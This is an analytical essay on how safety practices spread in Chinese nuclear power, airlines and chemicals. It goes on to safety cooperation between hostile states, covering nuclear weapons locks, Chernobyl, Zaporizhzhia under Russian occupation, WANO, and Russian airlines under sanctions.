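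In 2012 a publisher released a ranking of nuclear plants, then withdrew it. The withdrawal is probably the clearest sign in the nuclear case that plants were being compared privately. It also left outsiders without information they could have used to check whether weak plants were catching up.

Chinese operators have adopted peer review. The China Nuclear Energy Association, the domestic trade body, organises reviews in which staff from one Chinese plant examine another. This is diffusion in the strict sense, because the practice continues without a foreign team.

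Some support comes from outside Ding and Li's work. In *Capability Upgrading and Catch-Up in Civil Nuclear Power*, Brandt and Rawski (2019) were surprised by how strong nuclear oversight was in an economy where regulators often lack capacity. They also found corruption, and pressure to use Chinese components when domestic suppliers were not yet good enough. In 2010 a court sentenced Kang Rixin, a former head of CNNC, to life in prison for taking bribes. Visiting operators can't easily find such problems, since a faulty valve may leave the factory years before they arrive.

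An incident in 2021 casts doubt on how openly the industry handles problems. In June, CNN reported that the French designer of the Taishan reactors, in Guangdong province, had warned the US government about a build-up of radioactive gas in one of them. China's regulator then disclosed that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged casings, and said radiation outside the plant was normal. In July, the French utility EDF, which owns part of the plant, said its own rules in France would have required a shutdown. The Chinese operator stopped the reactor about a week later. The damage was minor, and reactors can run safely with a few leaking rods. But the operator acted only after EDF had disagreed in public, so private persuasion may not have been enough.

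### Airlines

In June 1994 a Russian-built Tupolev of China Northwest Airlines crashed minutes after leaving Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board. Mechanics had wrongly reconnected part of its autopilot. Chinese airlines had nearly a dozen fatal accidents in the 1990s, according to the Wall Street Journal report *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007).

Ding and Li give a rate of 183.3 incidents per million flight hours for 1994 and 28.4 for 2008, a fall of 85 per cent, or about 12 per cent a year. An incident is an event that threatened safety but fell short of an accident. The number of incidents fell less than the rate because flying grew so fast. If flight hours had grown by 10 per cent a year, the number would have fallen by about 40 per cent. A passenger should care about the rate, but an industry's reputation depends more on how many accidents reach the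 news. A fast-growing country therefore has to cut its rate steeply to keep its airlines from harming the reputation of airlines elsewhere.

Incident figures also depend on what airlines report, but a modern airline can hardly conceal a fatal crash, so fatal crashes are a good check. After a regional jet crashed at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, in November 2004, Chinese airlines had one fatal passenger crash in the next 17 years, at Yichun in August 2010. They then flew more than 100 million hours before the next, in March 2022. At two and a half hours per flight, that is about 40 million flights, roughly as many as all the world's airlines made in 2025, when IATA counted eight fatal accidents. The comparison is somewhat favourable to China, because the world total includes flights on old turboprops and into difficult airstrips. Even so, the improvement is too large to be explained by how airlines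 report incidents.

Boeing began helping barely a week after the Xi'an crash because its executives feared that more accidents would hurt sales. It offered free safety courses to hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff, and free simulator time to pilots. Later, Boeing and Airbus set up permanent training programmes in China. Boeing and the FAA also helped China rewrite its aviation regulations. Chet Ekstrand, a Boeing safety expert, told Pasztor that his team never simply handed over a plan and gave Chinese officials time to reach their own conclusions.

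Beijing had its own reasons to accept the help. The FAA was expanding its assessments of foreign safety, and a bad result could have led to restrictions on Chinese flights to the United States. Chinese officials also thought the FAA might press American airlines not to take on Chinese partners with poor safety records, according to the Marron Institute, a research centre at New York University.

More than two dozen American companies later joined a programme of technical help. Chinese regulators, airline officials and air traffic managers spent three months in the United States, some of it with major airlines and aircraft manufacturers. Such visits are a sensible way to pass on tacit knowledge, and they were also good for business. When Boeing held a seminar for CAAC and Chinese airlines in October 2007, Steinberg, the US official in charge of international aviation policy, thanked Boeing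 for organising it and discussed the two countries' growing air services (Steinberg 2007).

IATA became important later. The Baotou crash helped prompt a cooperation agreement, and China was among the first countries to let IATA audit all its airlines under IOSA. IATA and CAAC signed a memorandum in 2006 that covered information exchange, according to an IATA press release (2007). In a 2007 speech in Beijing, the head of IATA (2007) said that China's safety results had been poor in the 1990s but were now among the best in the world, with no accidents in 2006.

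IATA can have caused only part of the improvement, because Boeing and the FAA were active years before the agreement with IATA. Boeing had aircraft to sell, and the FAA could restrict access to a valuable market. Their conduct supports Ding and Li's broader idea that foreigners will pay for safety when an accident would harm their interests, but it gives less support to the claim that an association has to organise the help. The airline case is also a poor test of whether a collective or a club works, because IATA acts partly as each.

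Just before the Xi'an crash, CAAC's new head had approved disclosing scores of near-accidents, including cases in which pilots shut down engines in flight or scraped wingtips on landing. But people in Chinese aviation feared they would be punished for reporting a problem.

Ding told Schmidt Sciences that CAAC increased the punishment for failing to report, rather than protecting those who report, as the American system does. Harsher punishment can make hiding a mistake less attractive. Suppose that admitting a mistake costs a pilot one month's pay, and hiding it costs six months' pay if the airline finds out. Hiding it makes financial sense only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. If the airline doubles the penalty for hiding it to twelve months' pay, the chance has to be below one in twelve.

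Threats work only if someone can discover what a crew failed to report. A flight recorder will show a hard landing, so the crew has little to gain by hiding it. But there may be no record that a tired captain misheard an instruction and corrected the error in time. Threats are therefore likely to produce good reports of detectable events and poor reports of fatigue or confusion. Ding based his account on early interviews, and Chinese pilots would know best how well the system works.

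### Chemicals

The chemical industry made the weakest progress of the three. Responsible Care came to China largely through an association of multinational companies, and the national chemical federation later promoted it among Chinese producers. But China has tens of thousands of chemical firms, and a small one can make dyes or pesticides for years without dealing with a foreign company that cares how it stores waste.

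On 12 August 2015 a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin exploded, leaving 173 people dead or missing, many of them firefighters. The warehouse company, Ruihai, had illegally stored hundreds of tonnes of ammonium nitrate close to homes, and one of its owners was the son of a former police chief at the port. On 21 March 2019 an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, in Jiangsu province, killed 78 people. The plant's owner, Tianjiayi, had illegally stored waste that heated up and caught fire. National inspectors had listed 13 hazards at the site a year earlier.

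Either company would have been hard to influence through peer pressure. Ruihai stored chemicals for others and had paid for political protection with shares in the business, while Tianjiayi had already ignored warnings from inspectors who could fine it. In contrast, every reactor operator belongs to WANO, so none is hidden from its peers. This supports the idea that a collective has to include the weakest firms, but also suggests that including them is only practical in an industry with few firms.

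All three industries improved to some degree, so Ding and Li have no case in which safety stagnated despite an association's work, or improved without one. The chemical industry comes closest to a failure, but it also differs from the other two in several other ways:

| | Reactors | Airlines | Chemicals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | A handful of state companies | A few large state groups and some smaller airlines | Tens of thousands of firms, many of them small |
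| Oversight | One national regulator | One national regulator | National rules, enforced largely by local officials |
| Equipment | Mostly built since 2000 | Mostly imported jets, replaced often | Old and new plants |
| Reach of foreign advisers | Every plant | Every airline | Mainly larger companies |
| Safety progress | Strong | Strong | Weaker |

Any of the first four rows could account for the last one.

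### Regulators, ownership and new equipment

The strongest alternative to Ding and Li's explanation is that China built better regulators. Yasuda's *Explaining Policy Failure in China* compares the regulation of aviation, finance and food safety, using more than 200 interviews from 2013 to 2019. The interviewees included former CAAC officials, airline executives and pilots, who fill some of the gaps in Ding and Li's interviews. A single central agency ran the trials of new aviation rules and could enforce them everywhere. In food safety, many agencies and local governments ran their own trials, and the improvements stayed in small zones. Chemical regulation resembles food regulation more than aviation regulation, so Yasuda's account would predict much the same pattern as Ding and Li's without relying on a foreign association.

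Two crashes in April and May 2002 killed 241 people, though investigators blamed one on arson by a passenger. China's leadership then put Yang Yuanyuan, an experienced airline pilot, in charge of the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC). According to the Marron Institute, he could shut down airlines that broke the rules and dismiss ineffective regulators, and he had the 2008 Olympics as a deadline. In October 2002 the government also moved the main airlines from CAAC into three state groups, so the agency no longer ran the companies it regulated.

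But regulatory reform and foreign help overlapped. Boeing and the FAA helped write the rules that Yang enforced, and Yang negotiated the agreement that coordinated American assistance. In an interview in Asterisk's *China's Policy Failures*, Yasuda himself mentions help from Boeing, Airbus and the airlines, alongside CAAC's own pilot projects. Foreign experts probably could not have done much without a regulator who could give orders, and they helped the regulator learn faster.

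Delays allow a partial test, because the same agency regulated the same airlines but did badly. Yasuda says Chinese airlines have some of the worst delays in the world. Ding and Li's theory can explain this, since a late flight in Beijing doesn't hurt an airline in Chicago, which therefore has no reason to help. Yasuda argues instead that safety was a clear goal, while reducing delays meant trading off capacity, efficiency and safety, and officials in a punitive hierarchy did not want to propose risky solutions. The military also controls most of China's airspace, which no airline association could have changed, so the test doesn't settle which explanation is right.

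State ownership cannot by itself explain why Chinese airlines became safer, because the state owned the airlines that crashed in the 1990s as well as the ones that later flew safely. Soviet nuclear plants also belonged to the state. Yasuda points out that state-owned companies dominate both aviation and finance in China, yet regulation ran into different problems in each. State ownership might still help, because the government can order a company to spend money on safety and replace managers who refuse.

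Newer aircraft made flying safer. Chinese airlines gave up their Tupolevs after another fatal crash in 1999, and Western jets gained better warning systems during the same years. But new equipment did not prevent every accident. In 1992 a nearly new Boeing 737 hit a mountain near Guilin, killing all 141 people on board. An Air China Boeing 767 crashed in South Korea in April 2002 because the crew had prepared badly and the captain kept descending after losing sight of the runway. Airlines everywhere were also buying better aircraft, yet Pasztor reports that fatality rates rose in Africa and parts of the former Soviet Union while China's accident rate fell roughly tenfold.

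Because China's reactors are new, they have few ageing components. Many plants also share a design, so crews can learn from one another. But China has also had to get dozens of reactors with inexperienced staff through their risky first months. That required good training, which could have come from WANO, from French and American suppliers or from older Chinese plants.

**Slower growth** is the last of the rival explanations. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported that China had 10.82 gigawatts of nuclear capacity at the end of 2010 and an official plan for 40 gigawatts by 2020, and cited reports that the government might aim for 70 to 86. On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami at Fukushima, the State Council stopped approving new plants until it had new safety rules. Dialogue Earth's *Public fears check Chinese nuclear* (2012) describes a 15-month freeze before the government published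 a safety audit and a new safety plan. China finished 2020 with about 50 gigawatts, more than the official plan but far below the 70 to 86 in the reports.

The freeze gave regulators time to inspect plants and operators time to train people. It came in the same year as WANO's reforms, so their effects are hard to separate. The freeze supports the idea of shared reputation, because an accident in Japan changed policy in Beijing within days. But the State Council imposed the freeze, which no association could have done.

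Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Post-Fukushima*, asked whether the government's promises after the accident were genuine. They analysed newspaper coverage and found a sharp rise in official concern about nuclear safety. They judged reactor design and operation to be strong, but found that fragmented institutions, limited transparency and a shortage of safety professionals still weakened governance. Their judgment of design and operation is consistent with good WANO indicators, but the weaknesses in governance are a reason not to rely on those indicators alone. China approved no new commercial reactors from 2016 to 2018, but at least ten a year from 2022 to 2025. Those reactors will show whether plants can maintain their standards during a rapid expansion.

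Yang also tried to control growth in aviation. CAAC restricted new airlines, temporarily banned domestic flights after midnight and at times threatened to stop deliveries of new aircraft. Even so, traffic grew by 19.5 per cent in the first half of 2007, a pace that Yang himself said staff and facilities could not support. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007), which had given Yang an award the year before, was therefore too generous when it wrote that China was holding safety constant and letting the rate of growth vary. But CAAC was prepared to refuse new aircraft, a threat that neither IATA nor Boeing would have wanted to make.

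### China Eastern flight 5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. It was the deadliest crash of a mainland Chinese airline since the one at Xi'an in 1994.

The United States could take part in the inquiry because Boeing had built the aircraft, and its National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) extracted data from the flight recorders. In January 2026 an anonymous Chinese citizen requested the board's records under the American freedom of information law, according to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735* (2026). On 29 April the board released a 33-page report on the recorders, and it published the report two days later.

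China Eastern flight 5735 was cruising at 29,000 feet when the fuel switches for both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff". Both engines lost power, and the autopilot disconnected (Fear of Landing, *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, 2026). Business Today (2026) reported that the NTSB did not identify any technical safety problem with the aircraft.

Pilots almost never use these switches in flight, and an expert quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) said the actions looked like a "deliberate event". The recorder report does not establish who moved the switches or why. Bloomberg (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, Chinese authorities had not published a final report, citing national security. ICAO recommends publishing a final report within twelve months of an accident.

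If someone on board deliberately cut off the fuel, the crash is weak evidence against Chinese maintenance or routine flying, and it does not undo the improvement since the 1990s. The missing report counts more heavily against China's safety system. After the Baotou crash in 2004, Yang let foreign investigators visit the site within hours. In 2007 Marion Blakey, then head of the FAA, told Pasztor that Chinese authorities had recognised early that aviation safety left no place for secrets.

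An inquiry into a deliberate act would normally examine the crew's medical history, whether colleagues had noticed anything wrong, and whether they had a safe way to report it. Airlines in other countries could use those findings to decide how to support and monitor their own pilots. CAAC may have shared some findings privately with Chinese airlines, but outsiders cannot check.

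## What happens when relations turn hostile

China learned the most from Boeing and the FAA when it was on fairly good terms with the United States. Governments have also offered safety advice to outright adversaries, even about nuclear weapons. An accidental nuclear explosion can look like the start of a war, so both sides want to prevent such accidents. But a government that explains how it keeps its weapons safe may also reveal how they work.

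### Help with nuclear weapons

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Ding studied four cases in which the United States considered helping another country keep its nuclear weapons safe and secure: the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Pakistan after 2001, and Russia after the Cold War. Much of the argument concerned the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops a crew from detonating a weapon until it receives the code from its superiors.

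President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, and American officials hoped that Moscow would take it up. The early locks were simple enough for Soviet engineers to build from the idea alone. The Soviet Union later used coded locks, though it is hard to tell how much the American example mattered.

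By the 1990s the locks were much more complicated, and American engineers built them deep into the weapon so that anyone who tried to bypass the lock would disable the weapon. Explaining such a lock properly required discussing the design of the warhead. When Chinese scientists asked for help, the Clinton administration refused. Hecker recalls that the two countries had worked together on nuclear science and civil nuclear safety since soon after relations opened in the 1970s, but that their weapons laboratories had little experience of each other. The laboratories began a programme of visits in the mid-1990s, but it collapsed within a few years amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

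The United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not share the locks that prevent unauthorized use. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the US government had secretly spent almost $100 million on this help since the September 2001 attacks, including helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences and training. American lawyers doubted that sharing the locks would be legal, and Pakistani officers suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

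Russia received the most help. American and Soviet scientists had visited each other's test sites in 1988 to measure nuclear explosions, and the directors of the main weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992. The United States then supplied secure containers and better railway wagons for moving warheads. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security, under which their specialists worked together for years.

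Ding attributes the pattern to the complexity of what one side had to share. A speech can convey a simple idea, but sharing a complex device requires tacit knowledge, so specialists have to work side by side. Each government then has to trust that the visitors will not learn too much, and earlier exchanges build that trust.

The Soviet case is good evidence for the first half of this argument, because relations were extremely hostile. The second half is less certain. The exchanges with Russia resulted from better relations, and in the 1990s Russia was poor, cooperative and worried about losing control of its warheads. China was a rising competitor, and Pakistan had built its weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of earlier exchanges from the effect of these differences.

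If Ding is right, though, governments have a reason to keep specialists meeting even when they have nothing to agree on. American and Chinese experts on nuclear security have met several times since 2018, most recently in July 2026, in a dialogue NTI helps run. Even if such meetings produce little now, they may make help possible in an emergency.

Civilian technology is easier to share because it involves fewer secrets. A procedure for restarting a reactor reveals almost nothing about warheads, and manufacturers sell airliners to anyone who can pay and obtain an export licence. But the buyer of an airliner depends on the seller for parts, manuals and software for 25 years or more, and the seller's government can withhold them if relations turn hostile. The United States never had that kind of leverage over Soviet warheads.

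### Reactor safety before and after Chernobyl

In June 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It covered fusion, fast reactors and basic physics, but not the safety of ordinary power reactors. Contacts dwindled after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, though the agreement stayed in force.

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government declined an official American offer of help. But it let in Robert Gale, an American bone-marrow specialist, who reached Moscow within a week and helped treat firefighters and plant workers. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long account of the accident. The account was much franker than the experts had expected, although it put too much of the blame on the crew rather than the reactor's design.

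The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on civilian reactor safety on 26 April 1988, the second anniversary of the Chernobyl accident. They set up a joint committee with working groups on subjects such as fires, severe accidents and ageing equipment.

The Americans could also learn from Soviet work on aging reactor vessels. Neutrons from the core gradually make a vessel's steel brittle, and a brittle vessel may crack if cold water enters it in an emergency. Soviet engineers had started annealing old vessels, heating the steel to more than 400°C for several days to restore much of its toughness. No American company had done this to a commercial power reactor. American engineers studied the work at the Novovoronezh plant, south of Moscow, and the NRC published a report on it in 1991.

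Chernobyl gave the American and Soviet governments a motive to cooperate on reactor safety, but a similar accident in 1983 probably would not have been enough. By 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev was pursuing better relations generally, and he and Ronald Reagan had just signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. So a Soviet engineer who talked openly to Americans about brittle steel was doing what his government wanted.

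### Korean Air Lines flight 007

Relations were far worse on 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 on its way from Anchorage to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had drifted hundreds of kilometres off course and crossed Soviet territory. ICAO's investigators concluded that the crew had left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading instead of having it follow the navigation system. The Soviet Union secretly recovered the flight recorders and kept them for nine years.

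The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, which controlled air traffic in the area, still reached an agreement within two years. The memorandum they signed in Tokyo in July 1985 provided for direct communication between controllers in Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East. If an airliner strayed again, a controller could warn the Soviet side that it was a passenger flight. The measure was simple in Ding's sense because it was cheap, revealed nothing about air defences and required little training. The United States also had something to offer in return, since Aeroflot wanted its American routes back. Direct flights between the two countries resumed in April 1986.

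ICAO's member states agreed unanimously in May 1984 to add Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It came into force in 1998, but its record is poor. In July 2014 a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The ICAO Council ruled in May 2025 that Russia had breached the article, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice.

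In December 2024 Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft. A telephone line between air traffic controllers helps only if air defence crews consult the controllers before firing, and it helps less in a war, when the crews expect drones at any moment.

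### The seizure of Zaporizhzhia

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Eight days later its forces took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe. It was the first operating civil nuclear plant to come under armed attack. A projectile set fire to a training building about 300 metres from a reactor. No radioactive material escaped, according to the chronology in the World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*.

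The Ukrainian staff kept running the plant, but within days Ukraine's regulator reported that the staff needed the Russian commander's approval for any action, including technical measures. About ten people from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, were soon on site, and the IAEA warned that their presence could cause friction over decisions. On 1 October Russian forces detained the plant's director, and four days later Putin decreed that the plant was Russian.

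Europe's nuclear regulators rejected the decree. Their advisory group declared that Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, was the "only legitimate licensee" and that Ukraine's regulator should supervise it, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*. Russia created its own operating company and appointed its own director. The plant then had two rival owners and two regulators, and the control room staff had to obey the Russian ones because Russia had soldiers there.

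In June 2023 the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir that supplied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant with cooling water. Ukraine's regulator ordered all six reactors into cold shutdown, in which the water around the fuel is below boiling point and the crew has much more time to react if cooling fails. The plant's Russian management kept at least one reactor hot until April 2024 to supply steam for treating radioactive waste and heating the nearby town. Both needs were real, and the IAEA had suggested an external boiler to provide the steam. A normal plant would have had one regulator to settle the question.

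Russia and Ukraine share some safety standards. After Fukushima, Ukraine equipped the Zaporizhzhia plant with mobile diesel generators, one for each reactor. In October 2024 the IAEA team learned that two of these were in use elsewhere, one at a damaged substation and one at the town's waterworks. Two months later the team saw three new ones beside the turbine halls, which staff said the plant needed under Russia's post-Fukushima rules. Both countries had therefore learned the same lesson from Fukushima, and Russia kept applying it at the occupied plant while shelling and drones repeatedly cut the power supply.

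### Staff, power and inspectors at the plant now

Zaporizhzhia employed 159 licensed reactor operators before the war. By February 2026, 122 had left and 15 had refused to sign contracts with Rosatom, leaving 22, according to figures from Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, in the Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators*. Energoatom says training an operator takes about ten years. The company wants the plant back, and its count excludes any operators Russia has since licensed. Russia says all the staff have passed certification under its rules. Its regulator licensed Unit 1 to operate on 23 December 2025, and it planned to license the other five units in 2026 and 2027, according to the environmental organisation Bellona.

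An operator from another Russian plant with the same type of reactor could bring useful experience, but would not know this plant's repairs and quirks. Many of the people who knew them have left. In April 2023 the IAEA reported that the plant had only about a quarter of its usual maintenance staff and was short of spare parts.

Fear may do as much damage as the staff shortage. The Kyiv Independent reported that Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, has documented the detention and abuse of at least 78 employees, and a UN monitor said that one employee was beaten to death in a police station. Peer review and incident reporting both depend on people admitting mistakes, which few will do if they may be accused of sabotage.

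All six reactors are now in cold shutdown, but their fuel still produces heat, so the plant needs electricity for its pumps. On 25 November 2026 it lost its only remaining outside power line. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported that four of the plant's 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically and that staff later turned off two to save fuel. The crew also stopped the reactor cooling pumps, let the water warm slowly, and planned to restart the pumps from time to time. The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days.

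This was the 28th time since the invasion that the plant had depended on its generators. In January 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Energy had counted 12 complete losses of outside power. If the two counts measure the same thing, more than half of the 28 happened in 2026.

The IAEA has kept staff at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022 and at all of Ukraine's nuclear plants since January 2023. Each new team for Zaporizhzhia has to cross the front line, and the agency was sending its 25th when it published *Update 258* (2024). The inspectors cannot give orders, and they have sometimes waited weeks to see a roof or a turbine hall. In December 2024 a drone wrecked one of the agency's vehicles on the way to the plant, but the two people inside were unhurt.

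Their most practical achievement has been to arrange local ceasefires for repairs. In January 2026, after fighting had cut a 330-kilovolt backup line, both armies agreed to hold their fire while technicians from Ukraine's grid operator repaired it, according to the IAEA's *Update 337*. By late November the agency was trying to arrange a ninth truce. In each truce, Ukrainians restored power to a plant that Russia was occupying. Both governments would suffer from a meltdown there, and neither gives up much by agreeing to a truce that covers one place for a few days. The agency's wider proposal for a protection zone around the plant would have required much more of both governments, which discussed it for months without reaching agreement. In May 2023 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, instead put five principles to the UN Security Council, beginning with no attacks from or against the plant.

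### One association with both sides in it

Ukraine's plants had belonged to WANO's Moscow centre since operators founded the association in 1989. On 31 March 2022, WANO's governing board moved Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The war completed a change that had already begun. The Paris and Moscow centres had jointly reviewed the Rivne plant in 2017, in WANO's first review by two centres. World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reported that Energoatom agreed in October 2019 that Paris would run all its peer reviews from 2022, and that the chairman of the Moscow centre also signed the document.

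The closed Chernobyl plant followed in July, moving from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre. Russian troops had occupied the plant for five weeks, and some of its staff had worked for almost a month without relief. In *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), the plant complained that the Moscow centre had issued no statement condemning Russia's conduct, and called this silence "the last argument" for leaving. It stayed in WANO because it still valued exchanging experience with other plants.

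According to Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia’s nuclear terrorism*, Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, asked the leaders of the Paris, Atlanta and Tokyo centres to create a new centre for operators of Soviet-designed VVER reactors and to consider closing the one in Moscow. Kotin was recognising a real drawback of the split, since Ukraine runs only VVERs and Russia has more experience with them than any other country.

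The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) kept its Moscow centre open, and Russia's operator, Rosenergoatom, remained a member. In October 2022, WANO's board passed a resolution on supporting staff at Zaporizhzhia, and its London office began looking for measures that were feasible in wartime, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. The EUR Association, a group of utilities that writes common design requirements for new reactors, however, suspended Rosenergoatom until further notice. That was an easier decision because the group deals with plants that have not yet been built. If WANO had expelled Rosenergoatom, the operator of more than 30 working reactors would have had no obligation to admit foreign reviewers or report incidents.

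It is uncertain how much WANO still learns about Russian operators. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* reported that a team of 13 from the Moscow centre reviewed Russia's floating nuclear plant, and that Rosatom announced the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. A review is a weak check on a company that uses it for publicity, particularly when the reviewers come from a centre in the company's own capital. But the centre also involves other countries. Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026) reported that in April 2026 it brought together people from plants in Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus to discuss repair documents. None of these countries has joined the Western sanctions, so Russian operators now hear mainly from colleagues whose governments are on reasonable terms with theirs.

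Energoatom, the Ukrainian operator, continues with WANO's usual programme. Three of its plants completed self-evaluations on WANO's model at the end of 2025, and it planned to introduce the association's continuous monitoring at them in 2026, as far as martial law allows. WANO's regional structure has let two enemies stay in one association without having to review each other. It could not protect the plant where the conflict mattered most, because WANO can help a member whose plant is badly run but has no remedy when another member's government captures the plant.

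Ukraine has also asked for Russia's suspension from the IAEA's Board of Governors. This would be difficult because the agency's statute reserves seats for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy has called for amendments to restrict an aggressor's rights. ICAO's members could remove Russia from their Council more easily because they elect it by secret ballot. They voted Russia off the Council in October 2022 and declined to elect it again in 2025. Russia remains a member of ICAO and is bound by its standards.

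### Russian airlines without Western support

In February 2022 most of Russian airlines' large jets were Boeings and Airbuses, and foreign companies owned several hundred of them. Within days of the invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the supply of aircraft, parts and maintenance to Russia and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts. The United States imposed similar controls. Boeing and Airbus stopped sending parts and technical support in early March.

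Many of the leased aircraft were on the register of Bermuda, a British territory popular with leasing companies. Bermuda had delegated much of the day-to-day oversight to Russia, but it remained responsible for the certificates of airworthiness. It suspended the certificates on 12 March because it could no longer be confident that the aircraft were safe. Two days later Putin signed a law that let Russian airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register, and the airlines kept flying them within Russia.

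The Chicago Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once. The rule protects safety because one state must be responsible for checking the maintenance and passing on the manufacturer's warnings. ICAO told Russia to end its double registration of aircraft and in June 2022 published a significant safety concern about it. The FAA had already moved Russia to Category 2 that April, and the EU had put Russian airlines on its ban list.

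China's reaction is more informative because China had no wish to punish Russia. According to Russian press reports in May 2022, it barred Russian airlines from flying Boeings and Airbuses into its airspace unless they could show that the aircraft had been removed from foreign registers. In March, an official at Russia's aviation agency had said that China was also refusing to supply parts. China may have refused because it feared American sanctions, since its own airlines depend on Boeing and Airbus. The registration rule, however, kept out aircraft that no recognised regulator was overseeing.

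From 2023, Russian insurers and airlines paid Western owners billions of dollars for the aircraft, with permission from Western governments. This settled who owned the aircraft and so removed some of the registration problem, but it did not restore access to parts and support.

Russian airlines found other sources of parts. In August 2022 Reuters reported that they were stripping some jets to keep others flying, and a year later it traced at least $1.2 billion worth of parts that had reached them through intermediaries in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China and Kyrgyzstan. In 2023 Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for maintenance. A part from an intermediary may be good, but its papers may be false, and a mechanic usually can't tell how many hours a bearing has flown by looking at it.

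Information still gets through more easily than equipment. The FAA and EASA publish their orders to inspect or repair particular aircraft types on open websites, where a Russian engineer can read them. But the engineer can no longer ask Boeing how to repair a crack that the manual does not cover. Ding found the same division with nuclear weapons, where written warnings can pass between enemies but help that depends on people working together stops.

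### Russia's accident record

The crashes that many Western experts predicted have mostly not happened. From the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to the end of 2025, no Russian airline had a fatal accident on a passenger flight in a Boeing or Airbus. In September 2023, a Ural Airlines Airbus A320 with a hydraulic fault ran short of fuel and landed in a wheat field in Siberia, and everyone survived.

The worst crash of a Russian airliner in those years was in July 2025, when an Antonov An-24 of Angara Airlines hit a hillside near Tynda, in the Far East, killing all 48 people on board. The aircraft was almost 50 years old and Soviet-built, so a shortage of Western parts cannot have been the direct cause. Sanctions may still have contributed, because they make such aircraft harder to replace. But Russian airlines were flying An-24s long before 2022 because they had nothing else suited to short and rough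 runways.

Four years are too few to show that the sanctions did no harm. Russian airlines carried roughly 420 million passengers from 2022 to 2025, or about 3 million flights' worth at about 130 passengers a flight. At the worldwide rate of about 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, the expected number of fatal accidents is 0.6. Even if the sanctions had tripled the rate, the chance of seeing no fatal accidents would have been about one in six.

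Comparison with earlier years doesn't help much either. Three crashes of Soviet or post-Soviet designs between 2018 and 2021 (an An-148, a Superjet and an An-26) killed 140 people, far more than died at Tynda. Russia's airlines have long had a better record with Western jets, so a clean record with them since 2022 partly continues an old pattern.

Counts of engine failures and other lesser events would be more informative, and independent Russian journalists have reported increases. But they work mainly from news stories, and journalists and readers now pay more attention to a cancelled take-off than they did in 2021. The regulator has better data but little reason to publish anything alarming. The danger may also grow with time, as stocks of parts run down and engines need overhauls that only the manufacturer can do properly. Airlines can respond by grounding the aircraft, in which case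 sanctions lead to fewer flights and higher fares instead of crashes.

### What sanctions do to accidents in general

McLean and Whang's study, *Do sanctions spell disaster?*, looks at many countries, so it does not depend on a few crashes in one country. It compares the damage from industrial accidents in countries with and without sanctions, and tests whether the difference depends on political institutions. In its theory, sanctions have two opposing effects. They reduce business, so factories run less and have fewer chances of an accident, but they also reduce revenue, so companies cut spending, including on safety.

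In a hypothetical example, a group of factories has ten accidents a year. Sanctions cut output by 20 per cent, which alone would reduce accidents to eight a year. If cheaper maintenance then raises the accident rate per unit of output by half, the factories have 12 accidents. If it raises the rate by 25 per cent, they still have ten.

McLean and Whang argue that accident damage rose only in nondemocracies because governments under pressure from voters can prevent the second effect by enforcing safety rules. Their companion study, *Economic Sanctions and Government Spending Adjustments* (2021), found that sanctioned governments also spend less on preparing for disasters, which makes the economic damage greater when one occurs.

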